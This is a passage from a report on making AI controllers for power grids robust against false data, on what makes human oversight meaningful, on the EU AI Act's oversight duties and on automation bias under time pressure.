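Survival time is the number of steps before the simulated grid fails completely. Reward per action falls when the agent takes more actions for the same result, and on a real grid those extra actions would usually cost money.

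The first two tests alone would suggest that the agent loses little performance under faults or attack. The second is the more misleading, because it looks like a security test and the agent even improved on one measure. The good result may only show that this attack was weak, since the attacker changed fewer than two actions in a thousand, and the replacements were closer to the originals than in the other tests.

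The three disturbances were not equally large, so the collapse in the last column doesn't prove that learning caused it. A reading that jumps to a huge number is a much bigger disturbance than a 10% error. Size probably doesn't explain all of it, though. The agent did far better at the highest fault rate, when about six readings were wrong at any time and on average one of them was zero, than against an attacker who could replace at most three. A fairer comparison would let the random disturbance insert very large numbers too, and would test the learned attacker with its changes capped at 10%.

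The resilience figures can also mislead when read separately. After a false reading had pushed the grid away from its undisturbed course, the agent took about 300 steps on average to bring it back as far as it could under random faults, 452 under the gradient-based attacker and 1,057 (more than three and a half days) under the learned one. But the learned attacker caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps, 0.38 against 0.62 to 0.88 in the other tests. The count is probably low because the grid often failed before a second drop could occur, so it doesn't show that this attacker was the mildest of the three.

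Tjhay and colleagues do not specify what score a controller should need before anyone relies on it. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires robustness but gives no method for measuring it.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts attacked examples into the training data, together with the right answers. In the notation used earlier for the attacker's problem, it looks for the model parameters θ that solve

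min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change, and the outer part is the trainer's problem of adjusting the model so that even this change does little harm. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so trainers run a known attack and train the model on the changes it finds. The model becomes better at resisting that attack and similar ones, but there is no guarantee that it will resist others.

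*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a controller's measured robustness depends on the way the attack is computed. The attacker knows everything about a controller that keeps voltages steady in a local network, and may change each voltage reading by up to 0.1, where 1 is the target. The test produced 650 voltage violations without an attack, 3,000 with an attack that computes its change in a single step, and 5,437 with one that refines its change over 20 steps under the same cap. But the single-step attack was slightly more harmful when measured by the controller's own reward, which also counts energy losses and wear.

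Chung and Zhang then trained a controller on the 20-step attack. They introduced attacks after the first 1,000 of 9,000 training rounds, because strong attacks at the beginning make training unstable, and attacked about half the time after that. They report that the controller keeps voltages stable under attack in simulation.

A defence can also look good because the attacker in the test ignored it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Hoque and colleagues tested their detector against attackers of increasing skill. The detector uses a vote among 300 decision trees to classify half-second windows of grid measurements and network traffic as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack. Each attacker could change a measurement feature by at most a tenth of its usual spread. The detector scored 0.96 on clean data, where 1 is perfect.

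| Attacker | Ordinary detector | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tries random changes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Works out changes on a stand-in model | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Works out changes on the detector itself | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Does the same and also alters network-traffic features | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The attacker with the stand-in model did no better than random guessing. Hoque and colleagues attribute this to "gradient masking", because the attack follows slopes in the model's output and a vote among decision trees has no useful slopes. The next attacker showed that the detector was still vulnerable. A similar effect might explain why the gradient-based attack on the grid controller was weak.

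The attackers in the table edit the detector's inputs directly and could make changes that no real grid would produce, so these scores are a worst case. Hoque and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, on a simulated 14-point grid, in which every attack had to correspond to a possible state of the grid. The attacker still got most of its false data through when the grid had few meters, and the detector caught only 26% of the attacks. Training on physically possible attacks raised this to 53% but lowered the detector's score on clean data from 0.89 to 0.84.

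Another drawback of adversarial training is the computing time it takes, since the trainer has to attack the model repeatedly while it learns. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, consider it computationally demanding for the large models that now forecast electricity demand, and warn that it can fit a model too closely to known attacks.

### Proving a limit on the worst case

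Formal verification calculates every output the model could produce for a set of inputs, instead of searching for attacks. If all of those outputs are acceptable, no attacker can cause harm with an input from that set.

A toy network shows how this works and why it gets expensive. The network reads the flow r on a line, in megawatts, and outputs the size of a correction:

h₁ = max(0, r − 1,000)
h₂ = max(0, 1,000 − r)
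output = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 150 when r is between 900 and 1,100. Over that range, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 100. Adding their upper limits gives a bound of 200, which is too high to prove this. The true maximum is 100, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be above zero. To account for that, the engineer splits the range at 1,000. From 900 to 1,000, h₁ is zero, so the output is at most 100. From 1,000 to 1,100, h₂ is zero, so the output is again at most 100, which completes the proof.

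A real network has many such units, and each split can double the number of pieces to check, so verification software is given a time limit. According to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN takes a network, a set of inputs, a set of allowed outputs and a time limit. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown", where "unknown" means only that it could not decide. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) attributes the verifier's speed to graphics processors, which calculate many pieces at once.

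The method has been used on grids of realistic size for at least one task. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to estimate the cheapest way to run a grid's power stations within all its limits. They included the calculated worst-case violation of those limits in the training goal, so the networks learned to keep it small. They then verified every operating limit on test grids with 57 to 793 connection points, which they describe as a first.

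"Verified" here means that the calculation gives a guaranteed upper limit on the worst violation, and that limit can be above zero. An operator may then know that no line will exceed its rating by more than, say, 2%. That is useful, but it doesn't prove that every line will stay within its rating.

The need for a proof also affected the design. The most natural network for this job predicts only the power stations' settings and leaves the rest of the grid's state to a conventional solver. Current verifiers can't compute bounds through such a solver, so Giraud and colleagues also built a network that predicts every voltage directly. This network is larger, which loosens the bounds, and its predictions don't exactly balance supply and demand. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system.

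The proof relates the network's output to the demand figures it receives. If an attacker has falsified those figures, the settings are guaranteed to respect every limit only for the false demand. The definition of robustness is stricter, because A(x) depends on the true situation.

### Why a 10% certificate does not cover a replaced reading

Suppose an engineer has proved that a controller acts acceptably whenever every reading is within 10% of the true value. If the true flow on a line is 1,000 megawatts, the proof covers readings from 900 to 1,100. It doesn't cover an attacker replacing the reading with zero, though the controller may still act acceptably. The result can't be extrapolated to larger errors either, because somewhere between 900 and zero the neural network may switch to a different learned response, such as the one for a disconnected line.

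The obvious remedy is to widen the set to include a reading of zero, but sometimes no controller can meet the wider requirement. A line that carries 1,000 megawatts but reads zero looks the same as a line that has tripped. If the two cases call for different actions and the controller has only this reading, it must respond the same way to both and be wrong in one.

More generally, if an attacker can make two true situations x₁ and x₂ produce identical readings, and no output belongs to both A(x₁) and A(x₂), then no system that relies on those readings alone is robust in both. More training or a better verifier won't change that. The operator has to add a reading that the attacker can't reach, or add safety limits outside the model.

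The learned attacker in the experiment by Tjhay and colleagues could replace readings in this way. A 10% certificate for their agent, though true, would not have covered the most damaging kind of attack.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness without any analysis of the model's internal workings. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

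For a choice between two answers, the answer provably stays the same for any change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the size of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.1 and 97.7% of the copies agree, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.2. The software can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee comes with a small, chosen probability of error.

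R measures the straight-line distance over all readings together. An attacker who changes 22 readings by 0.1 each moves the input by 0.1 × √22, or about 0.47, which is well outside the guaranteed 0.2. More noise can enlarge R but also blurs the input. The guarantee is only that the answer won't change, even if it is wrong.

When Hoque and colleagues smoothed their detector with noise of 0.10, its score against the attacker who worked on the detector itself rose from 0.67 to 0.80. They stress that this is a measured result, since the guarantee applies to single inputs and not to an overall score. The smoothed detector also raised a false alarm in 9.1% of normal windows, which is one every five or six seconds with half-second windows. Smoothing also needs many runs of the model for every decision. Shi and colleagues add that its guarantee may not fit attacks that develop over time, which matter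 for demand data.

### Detecting bad inputs and declining to answer

A detector leaves the main model unchanged and is meant to flag unreliable inputs. It can only find manipulation that is visible in the data it checks. On the 14-point grid, Hoque and colleagues set their detector to raise false alarms in about 5% of normal cases. It then caught nearly all crude falsifications of measured values. When false data fitted the grid equations perfectly, it caught only 6%, about the same as its false-alarm rate. Attackers with partial knowledge of the grid were the easiest to catch, because their changes were large and inconsistent.

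Monitoring grid data over time helps detect false data, but less reliably once the attacker adapts. Hoque and colleagues tested two further checks on false data that leave every residual unchanged. One compares each new estimate of the grid's state with a forecast from the recent trend, and the other compares it with the grid's normal patterns. Both caught every attack that made a fast change. When the attacker shifted a voltage angle by only 0.02 degrees per step, the trend check caught 10% of attacks on the 14-point grid and 14% on a 118-point grid. The pattern check caught all of these slower attacks on the smaller grid, but only 48% on the larger one. The pattern check is also known to be weak against an attacker who coordinates changes at several points to imitate a normal pattern.

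Software can be allowed to abstain when its confidence is low. Hoque and colleagues found that the least confident 20% of their detector's answers contained 88% of its errors, and the remaining answers were 99.3% correct. But their 1,529 windows cover less than 13 minutes of recordings, so a person reviewing the least confident fifth would get about 306 cases, or 24 a minute. About four in five of those answers would be correct, and a practical system would have to group the cases to make the review manageable.

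Abstention offers no guarantee either. These figures describe the detector's ordinary errors, but an attacker can search for false data that the detector confidently accepts, as one did in the experiment with physically possible attacks. Such an attacker is trying to keep the case out of the uncertain fifth on which the detector abstains.

Some systems can't wait for a person to review a case. Shi and colleagues built a defence for demand forecasting that has to finish within 16 milliseconds, a limit they take from an IEEE standard on communication delays. Their detector flags suspicious inputs, and a second program repairs them by smoothing, using a similar stretch of clean data from the same customer as a guide. If no past stretch is similar enough, the program skips the repair and uses a simple forecast that carries recent demand forward. Detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on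 average and 14.50 at worst.

In the best configuration, the detector caught 96.2% of attacks, with false alarms on 2.2% of clean inputs. The program attempted a repair in 94.2% of flagged cases under ordinary conditions, but in only 55.1% during rare events. When it did attempt a repair, it made the forecast worse in 9.7% of cases during rare events, compared with 2.1% under ordinary conditions. The defence is therefore weakest on unusual days, when a good forecast probably matters most. The attacker in these tests knew how the defence worked in principle but not its exact settings, so it was not fully adaptive.

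### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector checks the grid's data every five minutes, and an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 intervals. It catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal intervals. Both figures are better than those of most detectors described above.

Over 10,000 intervals, which is about 35 days, the detector will on average raise 0.99 true alarms. It will also raise false ones in 1% of the other 9,999 intervals, or about 100. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

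0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. A day has 288 five-minute intervals, so roughly three false alarms arrive every day.

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing, while fewer false alarms change a lot:

| False alarms in normal intervals | How often one arrives | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
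| 1% | About three a day | 1% |
| 0.1% | Every three to four days | 9% |
| 0.01% | Every five weeks | 50% |

Shi and colleagues' detector, with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, would do worse than the first row. At the same frequency of attacks, fewer than 1 in 200 of its alarms would be real. Hoque and colleagues' detector had a false-alarm rate of 2.4% on recorded traffic from real substation equipment, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. They don't claim that a control room could tolerate that. One attack in 10,000 intervals is a pessimistic assumption for most utilities, and rarer attacks would make the share of real alarms even smaller.

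Passing doubtful cases to a person can still be worthwhile. At four minutes each, the time for diagnosis in the overloaded line example, three alarms a day take 12 minutes to check. If only 1% of alarms are real, checking them all is worthwhile when the harm prevented by catching a real one is more than 100 times what a check costs, and damage to a grid can easily exceed that. But a system that automatically disconnected equipment at every alarm would be wrong 99 times out of 100, so automatic responses have to do little harm and be easy to undo.

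The workload grows with the number of detectors. Fifty detectors like the one in the example would produce 144 false alarms a day, or one every ten minutes. Those alone would use up one operator's acceptable load under the industry standard for plant alarms.

The person also needs an independent way to check the alarm. If a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, a second positive result raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 50%. If the second test reads the same falsified data, it may just repeat the first result, and the probability hardly changes.

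## What makes human control meaningful

Human control is meaningful when people's reasons shape what the system does, and identifiable people can understand its behavior, influence it and be held responsible for it. Passing a doubtful alarm to a person helps only if that person can find out whether the alarm is real and can still change what happens next. A rule that puts a human "in the loop" does not guarantee either condition.

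### An idea from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, choose and attack targets without further human action. Critics feared that such weapons could not tell civilians from fighters and that nobody would be answerable for an unlawful killing. They also believed that machines should never decide who dies. Article 36, a British campaign group, responded with the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them.

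Many diplomats and scholars accepted the principle without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to provide one that engineers could design for, and they hoped to extend it to civilian machines such as self-driving cars. They began with a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe fear of open spaces fails the first condition if they see someone in the street who needs help and know they should go out, but can't. A victim of brainwashing fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's.

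Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of what produces its users' actions. They then turned the two requirements into conditions for the machine and called them tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system would behave differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to distinguish knowledge from a belief that is true by luck.

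One example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without mistakes. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Falsified data can break the same link in a system that previously tracked the right thing. An attacker who controls a line's reading can make the software report an overload whether or not there is one, so even a correct report would be correct only by coincidence.

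Robustness, as defined earlier, is the part of tracking that engineers can measure, but someone has to decide which outputs are acceptable, and for whom. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the reasons a system tracks to be the operator's. A controller that rejects an operator's instruction because a safety rule forbids it can still be under human control, through the people who wrote the rule. Their account also leaves open how reliable the response must be, since a reasonable threshold depends on the purpose.

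Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designed, programmed, operated or deployed it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for its behaviour. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of careful driving at the time of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

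At least one person has to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same split could easily arise between a software supplier and a utility's control room.

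Neither condition makes a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war is guilty because he or she is in control of it.

### What the person on duty needs

Tracking and tracing apply to people and machines taken together. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that the person supervising the system needs to meet to reduce risk.

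- Knowledge: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and an action that would reduce it.
- Power to intervene: such an action exists and makes a real difference.
- Self-control: the person can decide to take the action and carry it out, which exhaustion or hours of uneventful monitoring can prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

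Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with knowledge, power and self-control is morally responsible for what they do about the risk, and that their oversight is effective if they also have fitting intentions. All of this comes in degrees, and they don't say how much is enough for a given job.

The conditions help separate meaningful control from things that resemble it. An operator can watch a screen in the control room with no way to influence the equipment. Formal authority lets the operator reject the software's advice, but that right is of little use to someone who can't tell good advice from bad. Legal liability doesn't show that anybody was in control either, because under strict liability a company can owe damages for harm that nobody there could have foreseen.

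After-the-fact review can't change the decision under review, but it can reveal what went wrong and improve later decisions, so it still has a place in a wider system of control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor performance over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce rules and contracts. For example, reviewing last month's switching plans gives a utility some control over future plans.

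### Ten seconds, a late stop and an old limit

Under human approval, the system acts only after a person accepts the proposed action. An operator with ten seconds to approve a switching plan has the power to intervene, because the equipment won't switch without consent, but lacks the knowledge to judge the plan. Diagnosis alone took four minutes in the earlier example of the overloaded line. In ten seconds, the operator can read the plan and perhaps notice a wrong substation, but can't find out whether the line is overloaded at all. Refusing by default isn't safe either, because if the overload is real, the line will keep heating.

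Ten seconds may be plenty, however, if the operator studied the same plan that morning and now only has to confirm that two breakers are in the expected position. The operator must still be able to trust the indicated positions.

A system designed with a human veto acts unless a person stops it within a set time. But an operator who presses stop after the equipment has acted has no power over the situation, even if they understand it perfectly. People take about a fifth of a second to respond to even a simple, expected signal, so protection equipment that clears a fault in 80 milliseconds finishes before anyone can react. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option".

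If a controller is carrying out ten switching actions in a row, an operator's stop that comes too late for the first may still prevent the other nine. Anyone who claims that a system has a human veto should therefore specify which actions the veto can prevent.

If a stop button is useless, someone other than the operator is usually responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose collision-avoidance equipment takes over in an emergency. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, whether the equipment will let them do what the situation demands. A pilot who neglected that check may be responsible for being unable to act later. A pilot who reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors is not responsible, and the responsibility falls on whoever failed earlier in the process.

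In the last case, an engineer decided months ago how far a controller may shift power between two stations. Within pre-authorised limits like this one, the system may act without further approval. The engineer had time to run studies, ask colleagues and change the numbers, but may be asleep when the controller acts.

| | Ten seconds to approve | Stop arrives too late | Limit set months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
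| Knowledge | Too little, unless the operator studied the plan earlier | Possibly complete | Good for the situations the engineer considered |
| Power to intervene | Yes, by refusing | None over the completed action | Yes when setting the limit, none on the night |
| Self-control | Probably | Probably, but it can't help | Yes |
| Fitting intentions | Yes, unless refusing is bad for the operator's career | Yes | Yes, unless the engineer was under pressure to set a wide limit |

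The engineer has the most meaningful control, although people often regard the operator with the approval button as the one in control. Tracing can still fail in the engineer's case if the engineer assumes that operators will catch unusual situations while the operators assume that the limit makes every permitted action safe. That would repeat the gap between the programmers and the commanders.

### Why a hurried approval may not be control

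The case against the ten-second approval can be written as an argument with four premises.

1. A person's approval controls an action only if the person would have refused had there been a good reason to.
2. A person would refuse for that reason only if they could recognise it before the deadline.
3. Recognising it takes a certain amount of time, because the person has to check something other than the recommendation itself.
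4. The time available is shorter than that.

It follows that the approval does not control the action.

The first premise applies the idea of tracking to the approval itself. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 plans, of which 20 are harmful, and refuses 20. If the refusals are unrelated to harm, they will stop 0.4 harmful plans on average. A colleague with more time might refuse 16 harmful plans and four harmless ones. Both refused 2% of the plans, so they would look equally careful in a log that only counts refusals.

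One objection to the second premise is that experienced people often act well without being able to give a reason. Sterz and colleagues accept something close to this. They count it as a real decision when a worker sees a factory robot about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex. The worker recognised the danger, so the example doesn't refute the premise, but it shows that a fast decision can be a controlled one when the relevant fact is visible at a glance. An overload that may exist only in falsified data isn't visible in that way.

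The third premise is the easiest to doubt. If the software has been right 999 times in 1,000, an operator has good grounds to accept its advice without checking. The results may be excellent, but they come from the software's reliability, and the operator's approval adds almost nothing. The operator also loses those grounds during an attack, when the software's record on ordinary days is a poor guide.

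Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the task and sometimes on the organisation. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) separates situations where time is inherently scarce from those where an organisation makes it scarce. A nuclear missile typically arrives in under 30 minutes, regardless of the procedure for responding. The paper also discusses press investigations into Israeli software that proposed bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source in those reports described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, and another described pressure from superiors to approve more. A person formally made every decision, but if the reports are accurate, the shortage of time came largely from the organisation.

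When a power line overheats, operators have little time to act because of physical limits. But a utility that ranks its operators by how quickly they accept recommendations creates time pressure that it could remove. Amoroso and colleagues add that faster software doesn't necessarily give people more time, because they may spend the minutes it saves checking its output.

The conclusion covers only the approval. It leaves open whether somebody else controls the system.

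### Control exercised in advance

The natural reply is that people can exercise control before the emergency begins. The fourth premise does not hold for the engineer who set the limit, who had months to choose it.

The weapons debate contains the same disagreement. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda, a military lawyer, replied that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures could be enough. Commanders would then use a weapon only where they could expect it to act as they intend, and would answer for using it anywhere else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require someone to be near the action in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander would have to understand a great deal about the weapon, including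 whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

Critics can object that advance control fails in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose the engineer allows the controller to shift up to 150 megawatts, based on a study that assumed a parallel line was in service. Months later that line is out for repair, and a shift of 120 megawatts overloads another line. The controller stayed within its limit but no longer responded to the engineer's reason for setting it, which was to prevent overloads. An attacker makes the problem worse by looking for harmful actions that the limit permits.

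Engineers can partly answer the objection by writing the assumptions into the limit, so that the permission lapses when the parallel line goes out of service. They can also keep the controller away from difficult situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists, and a grid operator could similarly confine a controller to a part of the network that rarely changes. Neither measure helps when engineers don't realize they have made an assumption.

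An operator with ten seconds, though, probably wouldn't have noticed the missing line either. Live approval is better than advance limits in unforeseen situations only when the person has enough time to see that the situation is new. When there isn't enough time, advance limits are the better form of control, but somebody has to keep checking whether their assumptions still hold. This checking is closer to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, and a utility can assign it to people who aren't facing a deadline.

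### Operators who take the blame

If engineers and managers have most of the control, they should also get most of the blame, but often they don't. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator nearest to an accident takes the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology and the people behind it.

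One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the control system commanded a relief valve to close, whether or not the valve closed. The valve had stuck open, but the operators believed for more than two hours that it was shut. They made serious mistakes, but they were relying on a misleading light.

People in this position may not feel responsible themselves. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. The experiment didn't measure how a court or an employer would judge them.

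A defender of individual accountability can reply that operators are sometimes at fault, and that they are more careful when they know they will have to explain themselves. Sterz and colleagues consider this plausible, but warn that operators who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. Similarly, Amoroso and colleagues note that an officer who wrongly rejects the software's advice takes the blame personally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the software. This kind of accountability encourages people to approve what the software recommends. Judging each person by what they could know and change at the time would be fairer and probably safer. It would also mean asking who designed a process that allows only ten seconds for approval.

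In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies technology policy, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. The policies can then make flawed software seem legitimate and let the agencies that bought it avoid responsibility. Green wants institutions to show evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight.

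Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but point to studies in which people caught automated errors. They argue that regulators should work out when oversight succeeds before giving up on it. Green's examples also come from government decisions such as risk scores in criminal courts, where officials may never learn that they were wrong. Control-room operators often get feedback within minutes and can practise in simulators, so there is reason to hope they do better, but the evidence Green asks for is still needed. A utility could gather some of that evidence by inserting harmful plans into simulator sessions and counting how many its operators refuse.

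### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Payments are not on that list, and neither are railways and aviation, which have their own safety laws.

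Much therefore depends on what counts as a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrows the term. According to its recitals, the provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation don't qualify. A tool that forecasts demand to save money would probably not qualify, although forecasting inputs may be the easiest for an attacker to reach. A tool for relieving overloaded lines might or might not qualify, depending on the purpose its provider declares.

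Keeping a person in the loop doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the European Commission's draft guidance. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reported that the Commission had promised a final version by the end of 2026.

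Article 14 contains the duties on human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, including when it is wrong;
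- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Together these duties correspond fairly well to knowledge, power and self-control. Sterz and colleagues find little on intentions, and they point out that Article 14's list mentions the system's output but never its input. This omission is serious for an operator whose data an attacker may have falsified.

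Article 15 addresses manipulation more directly. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't specify how large a disturbance the system must withstand. A product that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The 2026 amendment repeats this rule.

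Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for a human decision, compare the time a person needs with the decision window, or require human approval of each action in critical infrastructure. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. A lawyer could argue that a ten-second approval fails the requirement that oversight be effective, or that a stop command that always arrives too late doesn't let a person interrupt the system. The provider could answer that the Act requires only what is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances, and that faster human action was impossible. Both readings seem open until a court or a technical standard settles the question, and the European Parliament and Council cite delays in the standards as one reason for the amendment.

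If a power grid controller halts during an overload, the line keeps heating, so "a safe state" in the stop requirement has to include whatever takes over from the controller.

None of these duties applies to infrastructure yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox places the critical infrastructure systems of Annex III in the group that starts in 2027. Under the transition rule in the Act's 2024 text, systems already in service when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by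 August 2030. A private utility that installs a control-room tool before the deadline and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for years without having to meet any of these duties.

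## How time pressure affects people who check AI advice

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers are meant to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much when they have little time left to decide. Psychologists have tested how people act under this kind of time pressure, mostly using puzzles, X-ray images and simulated drones. Few of these studies have involved control-room staff.

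### Four reasons for accepting wrong advice

Suppose software advises a grid operator to shift 150 megawatts away from a line it wrongly flags as overloaded. The operator accepts the advice, even though a second meter on the same screen shows that the line's load is harmless.

This is automation bias if the operator gave the second meter too little weight because the software had already supplied an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes discounting information that contradicts the automated output in its definition of the bias. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the software raised no alarm.

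Justified reliance on software with a very good record can look like over-reliance from the outside, especially if a check would use up most of the remaining time. A single case of accepting wrong advice is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance. Whether the operator checks more carefully when there is a reason for doubt is more informative.

The operator may also have missed both readings through inattention, perhaps because they were on the phone. Or they may have lost situation awareness after hours of watching a system that needed no help, so they no longer know which lines are in service and can't tell what the second meter means. A warning about automation bias wouldn't help in either case. A distracted operator needs fewer interruptions, and one who has lost situation awareness needs a more active job or more time to catch up.

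Agreement rates don't show which of these explanations is right. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes software in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials don't see the 18% figure when they use the software. Their high rate of agreement looks like automation bias, but many of the agreements may have been correct, because the 18% figure covers only the high-risk class while the agreement rate covers all prisoners.

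### When a hurried person does better

Time pressure can improve results. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task using an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable.

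Tunstall and Rice (2013) report in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* that people with plenty of time tended to ignore even a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, but under pressure they followed it and did as well or better. In the paper's own experiment, the benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people needed less help with those.

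A simple formula shows why the same habit can help or hurt. If a person follows the aid without checking in a share d of cases and relies on their own judgement in the rest, the share of correct decisions is

dr + (1 − d)u

where r is the aid's accuracy and u is the person's. In this invented example, the person is right 80% of the time, and time pressure raises d from 40% to 80%.

| Aid's accuracy | Correct decisions, relaxed | Correct decisions, hurried |
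|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 92% |
| 60% | 72% | 64% |
| 0%, in cases where an attacker has made the advice wrong | 48% | 16% |

The first and last rows can describe the same aid. It may be right 95% of the time on ordinary days, so operators do well to follow it, and still be wrong in every case the attacker selects. The formula assumes that u stays at 80%, but hurry usually makes people's own judgement worse too, so the formula tends to overstate how well hurried people do.

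### Puzzles, tumour cells and luggage

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked 316 people online to choose medicines for fictional aliens by applying a list of rules. Half the design had no timer, and the other half had one that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, though participants could still answer after it ran out. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. "Poor advice" in the table means either of the last two. Choosing an acceptable but inferior medicine earned half a point.

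| Arrangement | Poor advice followed, without and with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timer | Average score out of 1, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 86 and 44 | 0.66 and 0.51 |
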